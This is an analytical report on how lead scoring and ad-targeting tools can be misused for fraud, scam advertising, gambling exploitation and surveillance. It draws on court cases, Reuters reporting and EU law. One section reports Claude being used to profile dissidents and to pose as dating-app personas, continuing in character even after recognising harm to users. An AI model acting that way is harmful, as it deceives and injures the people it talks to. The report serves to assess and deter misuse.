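# Assessing the Misuse Potential of Ordinary Analytics Tools

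## How scoring and targeting tools work, and why misuse resembles ordinary use

Lead scoring gives each contact on a list a number that estimates how likely that person or company is to buy, reply or donate. Sales teams use the number to decide whom to call first. Lead scoring is one kind of marketing analytics. Others include lookalike audiences (lists of people who resemble a company's existing customers) and recommenders (software that picks the products, posts or advertisements each user sees). Software companies such as Salesforce sell lead scoring as a feature of their customer databases, and platforms such as Google and Facebook build targeting into the advertising they sell.

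These tools rank people by expected response, which is useful to anyone who wants a response. A fraudster could use the ranking to find people likely to answer a fake prize letter, an extortion gang to find companies likely to pay a ransom, and a security service to find likely dissidents. Target selection here means choosing which people or organisations to act against for a harmful purpose. The provider, meaning the organisation that builds or sells the tool and can restrict its use, has to assess the risk of target selection in a product that outputs a column of numbers.

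### How a lead score is made

Scoring and targeting tools use a company's record of its past contacts, usually held in a customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where sales staff log calls, emails and orders. *The relevance of lead prioritization* (González-Flores, Rubiano-Moreno and Sosa-Gómez, 2025) follows one case from start to finish at a company that sells design and manufacturing software to other businesses. The company's staff had drawn up a points table by hand, with 30 points for requesting a quote, 10 for downloading something from the website and 5 for a webinar. The researchers replaced those guesses with weights computed from the company's history.

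The researchers exported 23,154 records and kept 16,600 after cleaning, with 22 fields each. The label, which is the past outcome the model has to predict, was whether a contact had become a "qualified opportunity", a stage short of a sale. The inputs were other fields, such as the contact's industry and where the contact came from. The researchers fitted fifteen kinds of model on a random 70% of the records and kept the other 30% for testing.

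Logistic regression is among the simplest of these models. It gives each recorded trait a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a contact, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

Suppose the starting value *b* is −4, asking for a quote adds 1.5 and opening the last email adds 0.8. A contact who did neither gets a probability of 1.8%. For a contact who did both, the sum is −1.7 and the probability is 15%. Fitting the model means adjusting the weights until the probabilities match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. More complex models replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, but they still return one score per contact. The software sorts the contacts by score, and staff work down the list until they run out of time.

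A lead score predicts whatever the label records. In *SalesLoop*, a study of lead ranking at a Chinese carmaker, Zhang (2026) points out that a past sale reflects both the buyer's interest and the salesperson's effort. A model fitted to past sales therefore partly predicts who is easy to follow up. The software company's case has a different flaw. Its best model reached 98% accuracy, but the inputs included a status field that recorded whether a lead was open, won or lost, so the model may have been given part of the outcome it was meant to predict.

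Customers don't need a data scientist to do any of this. According to *Einstein Scoring in Account Engagement*, an undated Salesforce training page, the company's lead-scoring product looks for patterns in a customer's past successful leads, including any fields the customer has added, and scores current leads by how well they fit those patterns. For a companion product that scores behaviour, Salesforce recommends a year of engagement data and at least 20 prospects linked to sales opportunities. For both products, the customer supplies the past data that determines what counts as success.

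### Base rate, precision, recall and lift

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 contacts, 20 will buy, so the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait, is 2%. A model ranks the contacts, and the top 100 include 10 of the buyers.

Precision is the share of selected cases that have the trait, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of all cases with the trait that the selection catches, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, here 10% over 2%, which gives 5. A call to someone in the top 100 is five times as likely to reach a buyer as a call to someone picked at random. Dividing recall by the fraction of the list selected gives the same number (50% over 10%).

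The sales team has good reason to be pleased even though ninety of those hundred people will not buy. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is a poor guide here because a program that predicted "no sale" for everybody would be right 98% of the time. González-Flores and colleagues ran such a dummy model on their data, and it was 88% accurate but found no qualified opportunities.

Real systems come close to the invented example. In Zhang's deployment, the top tenth of the ranking contained 44.1% of the buyers, a lift of 4.4. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sales Lead Scoring with LLM-based Hierarchical Preference Ranking*, worked with 6.14 million leads from an electric-car brand, with a base rate of 1.33%. Their model's precision was 13.33% in the top 1%, a lift of about 10, and 25.76% in the top 0.1%, a lift of about 19. The top 5% contained a quarter of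 all buyers, a lift of 5. Lift falls as the selection grows, so a lift figure means little without the selection size.

The same study compared simpler methods. Sorting leads by sales stage and then by recency gave a precision of 1.50% in the top 1%, hardly better than chance, while a standard click-prediction model reached 10.14%. An off-the-shelf method therefore achieved most of the gain over the simple rule, so an attacker who loses access to the best tool may be only slightly less effective.

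### Lookalikes, recommenders, segments and joined records

A lookalike audience is a list of people whose recorded traits resemble those of people on a starting list. The usual method, described in *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation* (2023), is to label the people on the starting list 1 and a set of other people 0, fit a classifier to tell them apart, and take the highest scorers among the rest. This is lead scoring with list membership as the label. According to *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Facebook advertisers at the time supplied a starting list, chose a country, and asked for between 1% and 10% of its population. The steps would be the same whether the list contained past donors or past fraud victims.

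Recommenders instead rank items for a person. Collaborative filtering, which *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (2021) treats as a forerunner of lookalike audiences, infers a user's likely preferences from the behaviour of many users. If people who bought the same three books as you also bought a fourth, the shop shows you the fourth. Advertising platforms add an auction. On Meta's platforms, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), the ad with the highest total value wins. Total value combines the advertiser's bid with the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants. The platform therefore scores people for every advertiser, including advertisers who never asked for a score.

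Segmentation divides a list into groups. Demographic segments are based on age, job or location, and behavioural segments on actions such as visiting pages or downloading files. Segments usually have names, and a name can be a warning sign in a way that a score alone cannot. *Data Scams*, by the law professor Roger Allan Ford (2019), cites a list broker that advertised lists of "impulsive buyers". Iowa's attorney general alleged that telemarketers used the broker's lists for fraud.

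Joining records means matching entries about the same person across sources, typically by email address or phone number. Facebook did this when it compared an advertiser's uploaded identifiers with its own accounts. Credit-card companies do it when they link creditworthiness to names and addresses for a mailing. Thousands of data brokers sell files on individuals, as Ford notes, so a customer can score people on traits it never collected data about. Much online advertising uses a random ID number and no name, but contacting people by letter or phone requires joining records.

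### The same list for a charity and a fraudster

Suppose a charity and a fraudster each upload the same mailing history to a scoring service and ask which contacts are likely to answer a letter.

| Contact | Past letters answered | Months since last reply | Probability of answering | Charity's list | Fraudster's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8 | 1 | 41% | 1st | 1st |
| B | 4 of 8 | 2 | 29% | 2nd | 2nd |
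| C | 3 of 8 | 7 | 17% | 3rd | 3rd |
| D | 1 of 8 | 14 | 5% | 4th | 4th |
| E | 0 of 8 | never replied | 1% | 5th | 5th |

The charity mails an appeal, and the fraudster mails a letter telling people they have won a prize that they can claim for a small fee. Neither letter passes through the scoring service.

Ford says that advertisers and scammers both look for the people most likely to respond, but that scammers may also select for vulnerability, such as heavy debt or desperation for a cure. A customer's choice of inputs or label would show this selection, but it is weak evidence of misuse because honest businesses can make the same choice. Honest debt advisers also look for people in debt, and Ford describes car dealers who mail out implausible prize offers because the people who turn up are easier to sell to.

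Whether a ranking does harm depends on three things outside the model:

- **Whom the data covers.** A model of who answers letters means one thing for a shop's own customers and another for a list of recently widowed people.
- **What outcome served as the label.** Replace "bought a ticket" with "attended a demonstration" and the same software ranks people by how likely they are to protest.
- **What the customer does with the list.** A bank could rank its customers by their risk of falling for a scam in order to warn them. In a fraudster's hands the identical ranking is a list of victims.

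The bank's case shows why the data and the label are not enough to identify misuse. When a provider hosts the customer's data, it can inspect both more easily than the use of the list, which happens elsewhere. Even then, the label may be a column of ones and zeros with an uninformative name.

### Why a search for hazardous outputs finds nothing

In many assessments of AI misuse, assessors ask a system for something dangerous and examine the output. This works for malware because the evidence of danger is in the output. An assessor can run the program on an isolated machine and watch whether it steals or encrypts files.

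The charity and the fraudster get the same output, so any test that examines only the output must give both the same verdict. A fictional lead-scoring service has 20,000 business customers, 20 of them malicious, and every customer asks for a list of people likely to reply. A test that passes such lists catches nobody, while one that flags them catches all 20 malicious customers along with 19,980 honest ones, for a precision of 0.1% and a lift of 1. Making the test more sensitive does not help, because there is no difference to detect.

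The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general argument that misuse resembles ordinary use in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive email to steal passwords or plant malicious software. They point out that the text of a phishing email is ordinary, and that the malicious part is the attachment or linked web page, which the language model that wrote the text never receives. The model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, where the content is harmful however it is used.

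A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that the claim is too broad and that safety measures inside the model sometimes make sense. That seems right for systems that can produce malware, but it is less relevant to lead scoring, where the output is a list of probabilities and such cases rarely arise.

### Three ways harm arises

In the simplest form of misuse, a malicious customer signs up on ordinary terms and uses the list to defraud, extort or persecute people. The tool works as designed, and the provider's staff may suspect nothing.

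A different problem arises when a complicit employee at the data provider knows, or has good reason to know, what a client is doing and sells the data anyway. This was the issue in the US prosecutions over the marketing-data company Epsilon. Checks on customers do little to prevent this if the person who runs them wants the sale.

Harm can also arise when nobody picks out victims at all, because a tool that optimises response finds them by itself. Zhang's system shows the mechanism in a harmless setting. Each month it updates the ranking model using a reward for every lead:

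$$R = y \cdot \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} \cdot \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{T}\right)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the person bought and 0 otherwise, *r* is the person's place in the ranking, *τ* is the number of days until the purchase, and *T* is the 30-day window. A sale to the top-ranked lead on day 3 earns 0.9, and a sale to the 1,000th-ranked lead that day earns about 0.09. The formula doesn't account for whether the buyer was later glad of the purchase. That hardly matters for cars, but if the product were a fraud, the same loop would give the most weight to the people who fell for it fastest.

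Something similar seems to happen in advertising. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal Meta documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because the personalisation system delivers ads based on users' interests. Meta replied that the documents "present a selective view" of its approach to fraud.

Outside measurements fit this account, though they are small. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) tracked the ads that 132 people saw. Of these people, 36 received 80% of the deceptive ad impressions, while 80% of the neutral ad impressions were spread across 60. Advertisers caused some of this difference, since they included older age groups in their targeting more often for deceptive ads than for neutral ones. To isolate the platform's part, the researchers looked at ads targeted to all US adults.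 Deceptive ads' share of the ads people saw was still 2.8 percentage points higher for Hispanic participants than for others. An earlier experiment, *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), found that an ad's content and budget can skew who sees it even when the advertiser targets inclusively.

*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to standard ad auctions, which give a slot to the bidder who values it most and ignore the effect on everyone else. Suppose a seller of fake medicine values a slot at 5 and would do 50 worth of harm with it, while an honest seller values it at 4 and would do none. The seller of fake medicine wins, and the total value is −45, when it would have been 4 if the honest seller had won. A fraudster who advertises this way is a malicious customer, but may never have chosen a target, because the platform selected the targets using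 its own predictions.

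## Documented misuse: fraud lists, scam advertising and the profiling of dissidents

For nine years, a small sales unit at Epsilon Data Management, then one of the largest marketing companies in the world, sold lists of names to mail fraudsters. Court records from the case describe in unusual detail how the fraudsters used a response model to find victims.

### The Epsilon case

Epsilon had about 2,000 clients at any one time and collected records of their dealings with consumers. To build a list for one client, it combined that client's records with other clients' records and predicted who would respond to the next mailing. Prosecutors described this process in the criminal charge against the company, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Epsilon Data Management, LLC* (2021). Epsilon's Direct to Consumer Unit, which brought in about 1% of the company's revenue, served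 businesses that sold by post.

From July 2008 to July 2017, a unit of Epsilon sold data to dozens of clients that its staff knew to be frauds. Some wrote to thousands of people at a time, telling each one that they had won a large prize and only had to pay a small fee to collect it. Others mailed form letters from a "psychic" who claimed to have had a vision about the recipient. Epsilon's staff called such clients "opportunistic" and the people who answered them, many of whom were elderly, "opportunity seekers". Epsilon admitted all of this in an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021).

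Some of the names came from other frauds, but others came from honest businesses, non-profits and charities, including organisations with many elderly members. A person could end up on a fraudster's list by donating to a charity. In all, the unit sold data on more than 30 million people to fraudulent clients.

Two of the people responsible, the executive Robert Reger and the sales manager David Lytle, went on trial in 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* summarises the evidence. Epsilon's algorithms searched a database of 100 million US households for new "responsive buyers", and the two men used them to predict who would answer the fraudsters' letters. They sold nearly 100 lists to one client, who took more than $23.7 million from more than 218,000 people, an average of about $109 each. The scheme defrauded more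 than 12,000 of them more than 20 times each.

The court sentenced Reger to ten years in prison and Lytle to four, and both appealed. Konieczny (2026), in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*, reported that at the January 2026 hearing the judges questioned the conspiracy case against Epsilon's former business manager.

Epsilon avoided a trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company keeps to set terms. It paid $150 million, which Simmons and Sherman (2022), in *Data Brokers, Elder Fraud, and Justice Department Investigations*, break down into $127.5 million for victims and a $22.5 million criminal penalty. By the time of the sentencing, the compensation scheme had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people.

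Epsilon's model did the same job for these clients as for everyone else. The evidence of fraud was in the letters, which the staff had read. In April 2017 a new client sent the unit a sample letter announcing a prize of millions of dollars, which it planned to post to thousands of people. An employee listed several warning signs about the client to a colleague, but the unit still sold the client 5,000 names. In July the client reported that it had stopped mailing, and an employee joked that perhaps "they went to jail". The client then asked for more data, and the unit arranged a list of another 24,000 people.

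### How victims' data came back into the models

Prosecutors charged two other companies with the same kind of conspiracy. KBM Group ran iBehavior, a cooperative database in which clients pooled their customer records and licensed names from the pool. The database covered more than 100 million US households and had at least 2,500 clients. Macromark, a list broker, arranged sales of other organisations' mailing lists for a commission.

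| | Epsilon | KBM | Macromark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the conspiracy | 2008–2017 | 2012–2018 | 2005–2016 |
| Service to fraudsters | Predicted responders and sold lists | Predicted responders and licensed lists | Found suitable lists and resold victim lists |
| People whose data reached fraudsters | More than 30 million | Millions | Millions |
| Outcome for the company | Deferred prosecution, $150 million | Deferred prosecution, $42 million | Guilty plea, probation, $1 million in forfeiture and fines |

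At Epsilon and KBM, the results of a fraud became training data for later mailing lists. A fraudster licensed names and mailed letters, and some of the recipients sent money. The fraudster's record of who had paid was added to the shared database, where a payment for a worthless talisman looked like any other mail-order purchase. When the company next built a model, it counted those victims as successes, and people who resembled them ranked higher.

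The data was valuable enough to affect which clients KBM kept. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KBM Group, LLC* (2021), staff developed business with deceptive clients partly to acquire their data, which improved KBM's predictions for both honest and deceptive clients. When a colleague circulated one client's prize letters, the unit's manager replied, "Who responds to this stuff?? Obviously we have those people." KBM's finance department objected to a different client, but managers persuaded it to drop the objection.

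In November 2014 a federal court ordered one of Epsilon's "psychic" clients to stop, and Epsilon dropped it. But Epsilon employees kept using the client's data. Almost a year later, one employee offered a prospective client a model based on the scheme's list of victims. In February 2016 two employees used the same data to work on a model for other fraudulent clients.

Macromark got a similar result by reading letters. Its staff kept samples of each client's mailings on file, and when a fraudster wanted names, the staff looked for lists of people who had fallen for a similar letter. Prosecutors wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Macromark, Inc* (2020) that these were generally the most effective lists for a fraudulent mailing. Macromark also helped clients sell their own victims' names to other fraudsters. Norman Newman, one of its senior vice presidents,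 pleaded guilty to his part in the scheme, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *List Broker Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* puts consumers' losses at more than $9.5 million.

A broker told the journalist Jessica Heygate that smaller clients would have paid KBM about $60 to $70 per 1,000 names. At that price, the 350,000 names that KBM licensed to one "psychic" client would have cost around $23,000. The client's letters asked for $20, so one payment would have covered the licence for about 300 names.

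Printing and postage are the larger cost, and a ranking helps by raising the number of responses per letter. Suppose each letter costs 50 cents to print and post, and 1% of people picked at random would send $20. A thousand letters to random people then cost $500 and bring in $200. If a fraudster pays $65 for a list with a lift of 3, meaning that people on it are three times as likely to respond, 30 people respond instead of 10, and the mailing costs $565 and brings in $600. Under these assumptions, the list turns a $300 loss into a $35 profit, before counting anyone who pays twice.

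Simmons and Sherman object that the legal settlements left the targeting systems in place. The agreements with Epsilon and KBM required new compliance programmes but no changes to the algorithms. KBM did delete the fraudulent clients' data as part of its agreement, as Heygate reported. Deletion prevents the company from reusing those records, but a model already fitted to them keeps its learned weights until someone refits it.

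### Scam advertising on Meta

On an advertising platform, a fraudster can reach responsive people without buying a list or going through a broker or data exchange. Meta's internal documents indicate that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, so clicks identify responsive people, as payment records did at KBM.

The Reuters articles on these documents, by Jeff Horwitz and in some cases Engen Tham, later won a Pulitzer Prize. They include Meta's own estimates of the scale of scam advertising on its platforms. In late 2024 the company projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Another document put the number of "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, at 15 billion a day. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate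 ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, the company bans an advertiser only when that probability is at least 95%. This high threshold protects honest advertisers from wrongful bans, but it also spares advertisers who are probably committing fraud. If the software accurately rated 1,000 advertisers at 90%, 900 of them would be frauds and 100 would be honest, and Meta would keep all 1,000 as customers.

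Meta makes likely fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win an ad auction, a surcharge it calls a penalty bid. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue after Meta introduced the penalty. But a surcharge should drive out frauds with thin profits first, and a fraud that takes thousands of dollars from each victim may be able to absorb it.

According to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 was not allowed to take actions that would reduce Meta's revenue by more than 0.15%. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta estimated that scams, illegal gambling and banned goods brought in 10.1% of its revenue in 2024, and it planned to reduce that share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

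### A bookmaker's models of its own customers

Sky Betting and Gaming, an online bookmaker, analysed its own customers to market its products to them, with no fraudster or outside attacker involved. According to Computer Weekly, evidence at a British trial showed that the company held around 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them in real time. Its marketing team used models of how customers were likely to behave and fed their responses to each campaign back into the system.

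Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that one of the models predicted which customers who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, so that the marketing team could encourage the most receptive customers. Another flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the company could improve its offers to them. A bookmaker has an ordinary commercial reason to look for people who bet a lot, but some of those people bet a lot because they can't stop.

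The claimant, whom the courts call RTM, was a problem gambler during the period at issue, 2017 to 2019. He sued, arguing that the company's tracking and marketing were unlawful and had caused him to gamble and lose more. In 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour. The judge found that he had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but the consent was not valid because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose.

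The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in April in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), holding that the test for consent is objective. A company has to show that the customer did something that clearly signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they consented.

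The bookmaker and the data protection regulator had both accepted that a gambling problem might matter if the company knew of it or ought to have known. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, rejected that position, holding that a company's knowledge has no bearing on whether a customer gave consent. The court also said that the trial judge should not have found that the bookmaker used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing, or treated its profiling for marketing as necessarily unlawful. It sent the case back to the High Court, so the bookmaker's liability is still undecided.

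The ruling separates the question of consent from the question of harm, which an assessor might otherwise confuse. A company could hold valid consent from every customer and still use a model that puts compulsive gamblers at the top of its list. Consent records would not reveal this, so an assessor would have to compare the model's highest scorers with whatever the company knows about harm, such as which customers have asked to be barred from gambling.

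### Sorting and scoring people for surveillance

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several cases in which people used Claude, the company's general-purpose language model, for surveillance. These users did not need a table of past outcomes or a fitted model, because they could paste in raw text and ask for categories or scores.

The operator of one account, which Anthropic linked to a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, was building a commercial surveillance platform aimed at users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each poster's location, demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural) and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each finding. The platform also sorted members of the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government.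 Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real people.

Anthropic doesn't report how accurate the labels were, and mistakes matter more here than in marketing, where they waste some phone calls. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people oppose a government, and a classifier labels 90% of opponents and 90% of everyone else correctly. It flags 90 opponents and 990 other people, so only about 8% of those flagged are opponents. A security service may put the other 990 under suspicion for views they don't hold.

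An operation based in China used scores to recruit informants. It targeted armed groups of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from China's Xinjiang region, who had recently joined the Syrian army. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels with other software, then had Claude turn them into profiles. The profiles recorded money troubles, separation from family and disillusionment, and the operator picked out people who still had relatives in Xinjiang. Claude scored candidates for how approachable they were, much as sales staff score leads. It also drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and advised the operator during the conversations, though it refused some of the most serious requests.

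In a third operation, a unit that Anthropic associates with Iran's domestic security forces ran a social-network analysis, which maps who interacts with whom, over 155,216 tweets. The resulting list contained 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The unit also used Claude to build a front end for a case-management system in which each person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, next to a tab marked "action". The analysis was useful because it reduced the tweets to a list short enough for staff to follow up by hand.

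Anthropic linked another operation that used similar methods to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government. Its members gathered data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor propaganda to each group. Except for political alignment and arrest history, a marketing department would use the same fields to divide up a mailing list.

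None of these groups used a lead-scoring product, so the cases are only indirect evidence about such products. They do show that people engaged in surveillance want the same sorting, scoring and shortlisting that marketers buy. But Anthropic could read the posts and, in some Chinese cases, the users' instructions telling Claude to act as an analyst working for the state. A service that receives only numbers and an unnamed label would have neither.

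### A dating network that looked ordinary from inside each chat

A provider that can read every exchange may still miss the harm if it looks at them one at a time. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent roughly 2.36 million messages.

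The studio mixed in real people, about one for every three personas. It paid them to do what Claude could not, such as making video calls and following users back on social media, which made the apps seem authentic. Customers had a quota for matches and messages, and they paid to refill it. The studio's software also generated fake "likes" and visitors, and it tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a machine.

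Claude received little of this context. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, whose developers may also tell a model to stay in character. Whether a chat was deceptive depended on whether the customer knew that the partner was a machine, which in turn depended on the advertising. Claude could see neither the advertising nor the payments from inside a chat. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

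The pattern was easier to see across the whole operation, which used thousands of personas and many throwaway accounts. Many victims also selected themselves by joining a dating app and continuing to pay, so the studio had less need to score them in advance. A search for suspicious lists or rankings would probably have missed the operation.

### Undetected cases and missing comparisons

These cases came to light because someone had access to more than a list of scores. Prosecutors had the fraudsters' letters and the brokers' emails. Anthropic could read its users' instructions, Horwitz obtained Meta's internal documents, and RTM got much of his data through legal proceedings. OpenAI's investigation of a scam network in Cambodia, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), began with a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to talk to their targets.

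None of the cases here involves a customer who signs up for an ordinary scoring product, downloads a ranked list and uses it elsewhere. Such a customer would leave much less evidence. This kind of misuse may be rare, or nobody may be in a position to notice it. If each of the fictional lead-scoring service's 20 malicious customers had an independent 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that the service would discover none of them would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the service had no malicious customers.

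Published cases don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found and warned that its examples "aren't typical misuse". Even the harm in a detected case can be hard to measure. OpenAI estimated from the Cambodian scammers' messages that they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. The messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses and does not know the total.

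It is harder to work out how much difference the tool made. In the Epsilon case, one fraudster took $23.7 million from people on Epsilon's lists. Epsilon's contribution is that sum minus what the fraudster would have taken with the next best list. The charges against the three companies do not include response rates that would allow this comparison.

Prosecutors wrote in the Macromark case that fraudulent mailers "could not perpetrate their schemes without such lists". This is plausible for lists in general, since mailers need addresses, but it doesn't show that any one supplier was essential. All three companies were supplying fraudsters from 2012 to 2016. In December 2014, a Macromark executive offered his services to a fraudulent mailer whose previous broker had shut down to avoid the authorities. Macromark's lists of past victims also worked well without any scoring algorithm.

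Some attackers barely choose their victims. Anthropic's report describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys, while a separate program gathered stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. These two methods made possible most of the break-ins that Anthropic connected to that person. The victims were organisations whose keys happened to be exposed, so a ranking of companies by revenue would have added little at that stage.

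AI may help state surveillance mainly by saving labour. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once needed many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Not all of the unit's surveillance can be attributed to the assistant, because the government had paid analysts before and could have kept doing so. But the lower cost matters if it lets the unit investigate people it would previously have ignored.

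Meta's experience in China comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, although it measures the effect of enforcement, not the value of targeting. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion on Meta's advertising in 2024, and Horwitz and Tham reported that Meta attributed about 19% of this revenue to scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure. The drop suggests a provider can remove much of the abuse on its own service within months. Nobody has published figures on how many of the advertisers moved to another platform while the team was at work.

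## Describing the tool and listing its possible misuses

An assessor starts by noting which laws already restrict the tool, because a ban or a licensing rule would settle part of the assessment. The assessor then writes an inventory of what the tool holds and produces, and a list of misuse cases. A misuse case is a short written account of who would misuse the tool, by what steps, and against whom.

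### Checking whether a rule already covers the tool

Export controls matter to a provider with customers abroad. The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) governs exports of items with both civilian and military uses. It lets national authorities require a licence for surveillance technology that is not on any control list if it may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. They can do this only for items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. According to the regulation's preamble, items for purely commercial uses such as billing or marketing are "generally considered not to entail such risks".

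The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024) define a "specially designed" product as one designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Ordinary lead scoring does not meet this definition, even if one customer uses it against dissidents. The platform that an operator was building with Claude to sort Iranians by political leaning comes much closer to meeting it.

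Entry 5A001.j on the EU's control list also covers internet surveillance systems. It matches a control under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about forty countries. The entry applies to systems on carrier-class networks, such as a national backbone, that extract and index traffic and map who is connected to whom. It does not apply to social networks or commercial search engines, which process data that users give them. A scoring service processes records its customers upload, so it is very unlike the equipment in this entry.

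It is less safe to treat a marketing tool as harmless when it becomes part of a larger system. The Council notes that monitoring products outside the definition could fall within it when they are part of a whole system that includes AI or big-data technology. An exporter might therefore need a licence for a surveillance system even if the system's scoring engine would not need one when sold alone.

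An exporter who is aware that a customer intends to use a surveillance item for repression must notify the authorities. A theoretical risk doesn't trigger this duty, but an exporter can't avoid it by choosing not to check. The Council's warning signs include reports of misuse of a similar product and sales material that mentions covert surveillance, so an assessor should read the provider's brochures.

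The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Using a response model to find fraud victims fits this definition, and after Epsilon's nine years of sales to fraudsters, no provider can call it unforeseeable. But the Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of such misuse.

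Marketing is not a high-risk use. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists the areas covered by Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as specific examples.

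A small change of use can move a scoring tool into one of these areas. If a customer replaces the label "bought" with "repaid the loan", the same software becomes a credit-scoring system. Some Annex III systems can avoid being classed as high-risk by showing that they pose no significant risk. This exemption is not available to systems that profile people, which include those that score individuals on their personal traits.

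According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) treats a general-purpose tool as high-risk if the provider's documents do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. On that reading, a lead-scoring company that advertises predictions of "any outcome" takes a legal risk it could avoid by advertising only sales predictions.

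The Act's bans apply to systems of every class. One covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, if the aim or effect is to materially distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A customer who scored elderly people as targets for a prize fraud could well break this ban. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so it gives little protection against a security service.

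The newest bans concern AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break them even without intending such use, if the output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators could write a similar rule for scoring tools, but it would be hard to enforce because an inspector can't recognise a prohibited ranking the way they can a prohibited image.

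The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements and set the current timetable:

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including exploitation of vulnerability and social scoring |
| 2 December 2026 | The added bans on sexual imagery |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

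A private company's high-risk system that is already on the market by the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

For most lead-scoring services, then, the legal check ends with a short note that the tool needs no export licence, is not classed as high-risk, and that a few bans apply. This note does not show that the tool is safe, because both laws classify products largely by design and stated purpose, which stay the same when a customer is malicious.

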